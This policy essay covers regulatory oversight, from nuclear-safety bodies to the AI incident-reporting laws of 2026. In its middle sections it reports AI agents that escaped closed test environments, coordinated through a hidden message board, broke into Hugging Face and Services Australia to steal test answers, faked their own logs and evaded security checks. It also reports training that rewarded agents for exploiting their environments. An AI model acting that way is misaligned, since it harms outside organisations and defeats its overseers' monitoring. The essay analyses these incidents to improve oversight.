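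After operators at the Davis-Besse reactor cut back its emergency cooling, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, realised that the same mistake at full power could uncover the fuel. In February 1978 he urged the company to give operators new instructions, but his warning stalled inside the company. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also pursued the problems at Davis-Besse for months before he met two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979. Six days later, a relief valve stuck open on another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

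The NRC had received evidence of a serious near miss 18 months earlier, but no office was responsible for learning from such reports and warning other plants. It therefore created the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data in 1979. The office's analysts looked for patterns in the event reports that plants had to file. They worked separately from the staff who licensed reactors, so they did not have to defend earlier approvals.

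At the end of the 1990s, while senators were pressing the NRC to cut costs, it dissolved the office and divided its work among other offices. There was a reasonable case for this. Analysts who work alongside licensing staff may find it easier to get a problem corrected, whereas the separate office could only make recommendations. Plants still had to report events, and the industry had its own institute for sharing lessons. But the people analysing the data now had to compete with licensing and research for their managers' attention.

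In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up earlier experience of leaks and corrosion. The failure shows that the agency had lost, or never fully acquired, the ability it set out to build after 1979. The old office might not have caught the problem either, since evidence of cracking and corrosion was already accumulating while it was open.

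### Capture and drift

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual result, because each company has far more at stake in the rules than any member of the public does. Companies therefore lobby persistently, and the public seldom notices.

A regulator can be captured without bribery, because it may depend on the companies it oversees for data and for people who understand the technology, and its staff may hope to work for them later. The FAA, for example, lets Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. An AI regulator would depend on developers in the same way.

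The events leading up to the 2002 discovery at Davis-Besse offer unusually direct evidence of pressure on a regulator. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of reactors at high risk of cracking to inspect them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown the next spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date in February. The agency's inspector general later found that the staff had made this decision largely to limit the owner's financial losses. The NRC's chairman rejected that finding and defended the staff's judgment about safety.

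That dispute shows why capture is hard to prove. A regulator has to consider the cost of closing a plant, so a decision that helps a company may still be reasonable. Stronger evidence would be a pattern of favourable decisions that the agency's own technical findings do not support.

An agency can also weaken without any pressure from industry, because officials may be reluctant to admit that they were wrong to approve a product. Watchdogs can become attached to their earlier findings too. For example, the Australian Ombudsman's weak first report on Robodebt made it harder for his office to condemn the scheme later.

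A standing body can also stay focused on an old hazard. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which they considered the worst case. They paid much less attention to small leaks and confused operators, the combination that caused the accident. AI's hazards change faster than those of reactors, so a body set up to look for biased hiring software could be slow to notice AI agents breaking into other companies' networks. One-time commissions have an advantage here because they start with a new mandate and few past decisions to defend. But they can also be captured. The NSCAI's members included technology executives who had interests in its subject.

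### Sunset dates and the case against permanent regulators

A sunset date forces legislators to decide whether a body or rule is still worth having. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and many other states followed. Texas reviews most of its agencies about every 12 years and has abolished dozens since 1977. Supporters argue that without a deadline, a body can long outlive its purpose, because its staff and the companies used to dealing with it will defend it and nobody else cares enough to object.

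Deadlines can also give legislators a reason to listen to oversight bodies. The privacy board's 2023 report on Section 702 came three months before the law was due to expire, when legislators had to decide what to change. In 2024 they renewed the law for only two years and added restrictions on the FBI. The law is no longer in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* examines the consequences.

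A sunset date favours opponents of the body, who can let the date pass without having to win a public argument for abolition, as with the National Commission on Forensic Science. The date may also fall during a quiet period, when effective oversight has made the hazard look small. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by requiring a review after which the body continues unless they vote to close it. They could still put expiry dates on individual rules, which are likely to become outdated while AI still needs monitoring.

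Critics of permanent regulators point to nuclear power. In his May 2025 order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The critics argue that a regulator gets blamed for an accident but not for the pollution from a coal plant that runs because nobody built a reactor, so it keeps adding requirements even when they cost far more than the safety they provide is worth. If AI could speed up medical research, an overcautious regulator might similarly cause deaths by delaying treatments, without being blamed for them.

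Regulation only partly explains the nuclear industry's decline. Utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety requirements accounted for only part of the rise in construction costs, and that falling productivity on building sites also contributed. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 but entered service only in 2023 and 2024, and their cost more than doubled during construction. Accidents can also destroy an industry's political support, as when Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

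The critics' argument applies mainly to regulators that must approve a product before anyone can use it. An investigation board or a surveillance office does not delay a release, although reporting to it takes time and money. The nuclear record is therefore a much better argument against slow licensing than against monitoring a technology already in use.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress designed many American regulators so that a president could not dismiss their members over a policy disagreement. By law, a president could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members without alleging any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

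On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. It reasoned that the Constitution gives this power to the president, so he must be able to remove the people who exercise it, and that voters would then know whom to blame. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The three dissenting justices objected that Congress had considered independence essential when it created such agencies, and that the public and regulated companies had relied on it.

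The ruling affects more than the FTC. Members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over their removal (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*). Trump had fired Democratic members of several agencies, including those that handle job discrimination and unsafe products (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). By early July he had also removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission (Blacksberg, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*, 2026). If Congress created an AI regulator with powers like the FTC's, it could not protect the regulator's members from dismissal.

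The position of an investigation board is less clear, because the Court left open whether a president must control offices whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" and serve Congress. A board that only studied failures and reported to legislators might be exempt from that control. But the same opinion describes the FTC's investigative powers as "quintessentially executive", and treats any agency that carries out a congressional mandate against private parties as exercising executive power. The power to subpoena an AI company's logs would make a board effective, but it might also remove the board's protection from presidential control.

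Even NTSB members may not be secure from removal. The board's statute limits the reasons for removing a member, but in May 2025 Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, who then sued. The Supreme Court also left the Federal Reserve's position unresolved. In a separate, narrow ruling, it said the administration had failed to let a Fed official argue her case before firing her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

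The privacy board has the additional problem that its statute does not mention removal. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were illegal, but the D.C. Circuit suspended his ruling that July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The appeals judges wrote that Congress must restrict removal explicitly, and that they would not infer a restriction for a body that does not decide cases. They later put the appeal on hold while the Supreme Court considered *Slaughter*. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to side with the board in November 2026.

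### Which protections still help

| Body | Created by | How it lost force | What remained | Protection it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | The department dismissed its members | The order and empty seats | A statute and its own budget |
| Privacy board | Statute | The president removed three members | One member and the staff | An explicit limit on removal, which might not survive *Slaughter* |
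| Office of Technology Assessment | Statute | Congress ended its funding | The statute and old reports | Funding for several years at a time |
| Nuclear data office | The NRC | The NRC divided up its work | Event reports and scattered analysts | A law requiring a separate office |

A body created by statute is safer than one created by executive order because a president cannot repeal a statute alone. It is also easier to revive. The privacy board, for example, regained a quorum in 2018 once the Senate had confirmed new members. But as the table shows, a body can remain in law for decades after it has stopped doing its work.

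Fixed, staggered terms no longer stop a president from dismissing the heads of a federal regulator. They still help somewhat, because a president who dismisses no one cannot fill every seat at once, and an early dismissal attracts attention. Who makes the appointments also matters, since NASA's administrator could replace critics on the agency's safety panel.

A separate source of money protects a body from Congress's annual budget disputes, but not from its own leader. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom the president had chosen, requested no money for the next quarter. A body that depends on company fees may hesitate to shrink the industry that pays them.

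Subpoena power makes a body less dependent on the goodwill of the companies it investigates, though it does not prevent the body from being closed. Greene proposes limited subpoena power for the cyber board, with officials outside the board approving each use. He expects companies would usually cooperate once they knew the power existed.

Congress could also place a body under its own control. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Such a body would be outside the president's control and could investigate AI failures for legislators, but it could not order a company to correct anything. The Office of Technology Assessment also shows how easily Congress can defund one.

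Some of a board's functions can continue even when it has no members. If a law requires companies to report serious AI failures and career staff to publish the reports every month, the staff will keep publishing when the board has no quorum, as long as they have money and nobody orders them to stop. Universities, journalists and state governments can then search the reports for patterns. The *Slaughter* ruling does not apply to state agencies or other countries, so a state regulator that receives the same reports could also keep investigating.

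## What existing reporting rules caught in the AI incidents of 2026

When AI agents began breaking into outside organisations in 2026, some AI developers already had a legal duty to report serious failures. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or opening web pages. Nobody had meant these agents to attack a real organisation. The best-documented break-ins all came to light through victims, journalists or the companies themselves, sometimes months later, rather than through the reporting rules.

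### The rules in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to pick out the most powerful models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

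The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
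- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A thief could therefore copy a leading model, and its developer would have nothing to report unless somebody got hurt.

The report can be very short, but it must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved use of the model inside the company. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary without company names.

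Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give California some information about models that nobody outside the developer can use yet, but the developers write the assessments themselves.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma that SB 53 is meant to ease. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people unprotected. The law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws, but this works only if companies have to report the incidents worth learning from.

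New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report one, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice are the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and to keep the model and its infrastructure secure. Under the Act, serious incidents include a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026.

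A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents without "undue delay". It allows 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta declined.

A US federal order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of models before release. Even if a developer takes part, a review of the release-ready model may not reveal what an earlier version did during training.

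### The break-ins and who discovered them

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends wider incident reporting and refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters later linked OpenAI to a third case, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

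Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three unnamed organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterwards, and Google has confirmed that its models entered outside companies' systems during tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosures that summer triggered California's SB 53.

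| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company knew | When authorities were told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: German website | May | — | — | — | September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI: Services Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
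| Anthropic: at least three organisations | By July | — | By July | — | July, from Anthropic |
| Meta | By August | — | By August | — | By August, from Meta |
| Google | By September | — | By September | — | September, from Google |

The early dates for Anthropic, Meta and Google are upper limits, because they come from the companies' disclosures and the break-ins happened before those disclosures.

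Several of these agents were still in training or under test, so oversight that begins when a product goes on sale would have missed them. The definition of deployment therefore has to include use inside a company. Once an agent can reach the internet, it can harm outsiders even if it is not for sale. An unreleased agent may also be more dangerous than the version customers eventually get. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the models involved lacked the cybersecurity safeguards the company puts on its products.

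### Hugging Face and the Californian threshold

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet from an environment meant to be closed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The people on call decided that the test could continue.

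About 1,200 agents found the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face in July. They reached 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. The company went to the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, 23 days after the second alert, and told the public the next day.

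The detection delay depends on which failure is counted. OpenAI's staff noticed almost from the start that models were getting out, but the company did not know that the models had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four reporting categories clearly did not apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category is deception, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found each of its conditions open to argument.

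| Condition | Reason to think the incident met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available, without hiding anything |
| This happened outside a test designed to produce the behaviour | OpenAI was measuring hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company | The agents were taking a hacking test at the time |
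| It showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Agents that can attack without human direction could do more damage | So could most improved models, and this incident did little physical or financial harm |

The best evidence on the first condition came out after Arnold and Llerena wrote in July and after Snow spoke. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published an analysis of the attack, which found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and evaded automated security checks at both companies. It is now hard to argue that the agents hid nothing. It is still doubtful that the third condition was met, and a developer has to report only if all three are. The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

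Under this definition, a developer has to answer the hardest questions before it reports. A company cannot know whether its model deceived it, or how much the risk of catastrophe has risen, until somebody has investigated, but the report is meant to prompt that investigation. Driverless-car companies face a simpler test because they must report certain crashes whatever the cause. A similar rule for AI might require a report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission.

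A high threshold also excludes nearly all near misses. Suppose that 1 break-in in 500 injures somebody. The chance that 36 break-ins injure nobody is then about 93%, since (499/500)³⁶ ≈ 0.93. A law that required reporting only after an injury would probably have produced no reports, even though each break-in gave the companies a chance to learn what was going wrong.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether a lack of news means that no incidents occurred, that incidents fell below the reporting threshold, or that companies failed to report them.

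### Who investigated OpenAI

The date and short description in a report to California would have answered few of the important questions. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before and how long it took to notice. OpenAI's 37-page technical report, published the same day as the outside analysis, answered some of these questions.

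OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Mission Local gives a longer period, 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the first warning in late May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

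METR and Redwood still produced a detailed account of how the agents had cooperated, which they could not have done without OpenAI's permission. But Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, points out that AI companies generally control the scope, terms and timing of such reviews. By contrast, Boeing supplies experts to an NTSB investigation but cannot choose which weeks the board examines.

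It is unclear how much OpenAI told the federal government at first. When The National (2026) asked the FBI in July whether OpenAI had reported the attack, the bureau declined to comment. State attorneys general used their general legal powers instead. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and California's announced an investigation. Members of Congress also asked for key records, with little success.

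An investigation has to go beyond the break-in itself, as one of the technical report's findings shows. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when the proper tools failed. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to read the original, copied the answer and received the reward. Closing the route that the agents used to reach Hugging Face would not remove this habit, which could show up again somewhere else.

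### The breach at Services Australia

The Australian break-in began after OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Canberra time. It retrieved both public and non-public data there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

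Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The government released them in November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, so the full sequence became public only five months after the event.

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of training and test runs, which it might never have done if Hugging Face had not detected a separate attack on its own systems. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Services Australia breach by 12 August.

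OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. At 2.42 am on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message at 2.12 pm the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September.

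The announcement came 96 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, knew but had not told Services Australia for at least 29, and had already emailed the agency for the last 13. Most of the delay came before the government could have acted, but a faster email to the same inbox would not have solved the whole problem, because a report also needs to reach someone responsible for passing it on.

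Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI said it waited to share its findings because it wanted to present a full account and needed time to investigate. The company now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Airlines, by contrast, must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, before any investigation.

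If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it did. But the breach hurt nobody, so it would almost certainly have fallen below the Californian threshold as well. Australian privacy law did not lead to a report either, because it puts the duty to report a data breach on the organisation that holds the data, and Services Australia had not noticed the breach.

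OpenAI was therefore applying its own threshold. It told the responsible agencies about the incidents it considered serious, which also included breaches at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. It decided that the agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below the threshold because it "seemed consistent with public access". That may be a fair judgment, but a government would normally want to decide for itself whether somebody has misused its systems. On 2 October the company revealed a breach at another agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

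### Europe's inquiry and the research exemption

The European Commission has stronger powers than California's emergency office, but it has moved slowly. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and the three organisations that an Anthropic model had entered. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that the companies had already volunteered some documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

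The Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Commission may have to show that the Act covers these incidents before it can fine anyone over them. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether it does. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to OpenAI, the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype it had never released. On a plain reading, the exclusion fits that model well.

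The agents ran on two models, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the European market, the reporting duty may have applied to its part in the attack.

The exclusion also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The agents acted on real servers, but the Act defines this testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident does not fit that definition well.

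The separate duty to keep infrastructure secure may support a better argument. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. If those systems also held models that OpenAI was selling in Europe, the attack exposed weak protection of those models too, and the prototype's status would matter much less.

Lawmakers had good reason to exempt research, since few scientists could work if they had to report every failed experiment to EU regulators. The exemption makes most sense when an experiment affects only the people running it, and is much harder to defend once the experiment has reached another company's servers.

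Even if the Act applies, the harm to Hugging Face's property may not have been serious enough for the break-in to count as a serious incident. The code of practice is clearer because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. The attack also happened shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally, but three of its four categories of reportable incident require injury or enormous damage. The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm but may not cover unreleased models. If an unreleased model breaks into a company without injuring anyone, the incident can fall outside both laws.

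### Harm to people who use chatbots

The public learned about harm to individual chatbot users mainly from lawsuits and state attorneys general. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about his distress. They sued OpenAI that August.

Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company had a clear warning and nobody with the power to intervene acted on it. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

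On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness that single-question tests don't detect. The company introduced parental controls about a month later, and in October it published estimates of how many users showed signs of a crisis.

In a similar earlier case, Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died in February 2024, and she sued the chatbot company Character.AI that October. In late 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In both cases a bereaved parent detected the problem, and these changes to the product came at least five months after the death.

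SB 53 would not have required a report of either death. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot is not a loss of control in the law's sense, and a single death is far below the threshold of 50 deaths. The European definition is broader and includes deaths that an AI system indirectly led to. A similar case in Europe might well have to be reported if the developer learned of it and accepted that the chatbot had played a part.

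A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how often they have referred users to crisis services. These figures will help to show how many people need help, but not how often the chatbot made matters worse.

Lawsuits help find failures because a court can order a company to produce its records. The High Court relied on Fujitsu's internal records in the same way to establish the faults in Horizon. But somebody first has to suspect the product, find a lawyer and be willing to make a family tragedy public. The company can also settle before the evidence comes out, as Character.AI agreed to do with Garcia in January 2026. And a court decides one family's case without working out how often the same thing happens to other users.

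State attorneys general can fill some of these gaps. They can demand documents under consumer protection law without waiting for a victim to sue, and they can combine complaints from across a state. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to the leading AI companies about child safety, partly in response to a Reuters report on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. So journalists had again noticed the problem before any official. Attorneys general have since sued chatbot companies.

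The AI agents' break-ins were in some ways easier to find than deaths linked to chatbots. Servers keep logs, and security teams are paid to look for traces of intruders. Nobody has the job of looking for signs of harm in a teenager's private conversation with a chatbot. As with Vioxx, each death also resembles deaths that happen without the product, so even a doctor or coroner may not consider the chatbot as a possible cause.

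### Which steps failed

Detection, investigation, correction and a later check on the correction did not break down in the same place each time.

| Case | First step that failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Investigation | OpenAI had two warnings but did not follow them up far enough to stop the test |
| Services Australia | Detection | Neither the agency nor OpenAI noticed the breach when it happened; OpenAI's late report then held up the repair |
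| Anthropic, Meta and Google | Independent investigation | The public depended on what each company chose to disclose, and Anthropic did not name the organisations affected |
| Individual chatbot users | Detection | Families found the conversations after a death, although the company may have had warnings |

Lower reporting thresholds would have helped most with the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had been required to report its models' escape in late May, an outside official could have asked why the test was still running about six weeks before the attack. The same rule would not have helped Services Australia before August, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. The remedy in that case is better monitoring inside the company and better logs at the agency.

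Correction went further than investigation in the OpenAI cases. The company says it now blocks live internet access in the research environments involved and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. These changes are useful, but the terms of METR and Redwood's August analysis excluded them, and no law required OpenAI to let anyone else test whether agents had stopped looking for ways out of these environments.

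## Commissions that lead to standing bodies, and the current proposals

Nobody outside OpenAI was required to test its repairs, because no legislature had given a public body that job. Legislators can give the job to an existing agency or create a new one. A temporary commission often draws up the plan, as the drug-safety committee whose advice led to Sentinel did in 2006. Britain had already used one for fertility treatment, and the United Nations and California have since used them for AI.

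### From the Warnock committee to a fertility regulator

In July 1978 an Englishwoman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Britain had no law on the technique or on research using human embryos. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 under the moral philosopher Mary Warnock, and the committee reported two years later.

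The committee's main proposal was a permanent authority to license clinics and embryo research. It also wanted to criminalise keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Three members opposed all embryo research, but the limit gave the majority a clear boundary that an inspector could check.

Parliament took until 1990 to pass the law. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the professional college for obstetricians set up a voluntary authority, which inspected clinics and issued licences without any legal power. Clinics had good reason to cooperate, since the alternative might have been a ban. The permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), took over in August 1991, seven years after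 Warnock's report. By then Parliament had several years of evidence that licensing could work. Voluntary agreements with AI developers could provide similar evidence, but developers may not take them seriously unless they expect stricter rules if the agreements fail.

Clinics must report mistakes and near misses to the HFEA, which also follows new techniques. Between 2011 and 2016 its expert panels carried out four safety reviews of mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a second woman's egg to prevent an inherited disease. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015, three decades after Warnock's committee closed.

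A temporary inquiry can help to correct a standing body as well as to create one. In 2002 it emerged that a hospital in Leeds had used the wrong man's sperm in a couple's fertility treatment, and the woman had given birth to twins. The government asked Brian Toft, a specialist in risk management, to investigate. He criticised both the hospital and the inspections by the regulator, the HFEA.

### The United Nations' scientific panel

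In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a temporary advisory body of 39 experts on AI. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel that would give governments a shared account of AI's capabilities and risks. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, almost 18 months after the advisory body's report.

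The panel reviews existing research and issues regular reports, but it cannot make rules or demand a company's records. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists lose credibility if politicians influence their findings. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has already voted against appointing the panel's members.

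The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. A permanent panel can publish what it knows at each stage and correct itself later, although this does not remove the problem.

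The first single-subject brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September, examined the attack on Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

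The brief appeared two months after OpenAI disclosed its role, which was quick for a UN body and possible only because the panel already existed. But it came out two days before Australia's prime minister announced the breach at Services Australia, which OpenAI had known about for almost six weeks. Without the power to demand records, the panel generally has to wait for a company or government to disclose an incident.

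### California's working group and its successors

California's AI law began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. He asked three academics to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. Their advice was likely to matter elsewhere, because California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to the Governor of California (2025).

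The group issued its final report on 17 June 2025. According to GovTech, its main principles included more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a way to report the effects of AI after release. Ziosi traces SB 53's approach to this report. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it.

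SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a little over six months after the report. California could move quickly partly because it relied on existing offices rather than creating a regulator. Under the text published by the California Legislature, incident reports go to the state's emergency office, and the attorney general enforces the civil penalties.

The working group's idea of incident reporting thus became law, but legislators set the threshold too high to cover the best-documented break-ins of 2026. The group had finished its work by then, so Newsom had to start again. On 18 September 2026 he told state agencies to develop AI safety rules, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He also convened four outside experts. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them and the emergency office, and published its recommendations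 two months later. It could work that quickly partly because its permanent staff did not have to find offices or hire a secretariat first.

The Governor of California summarises the recommendations:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which currently write their own.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more safety incidents.
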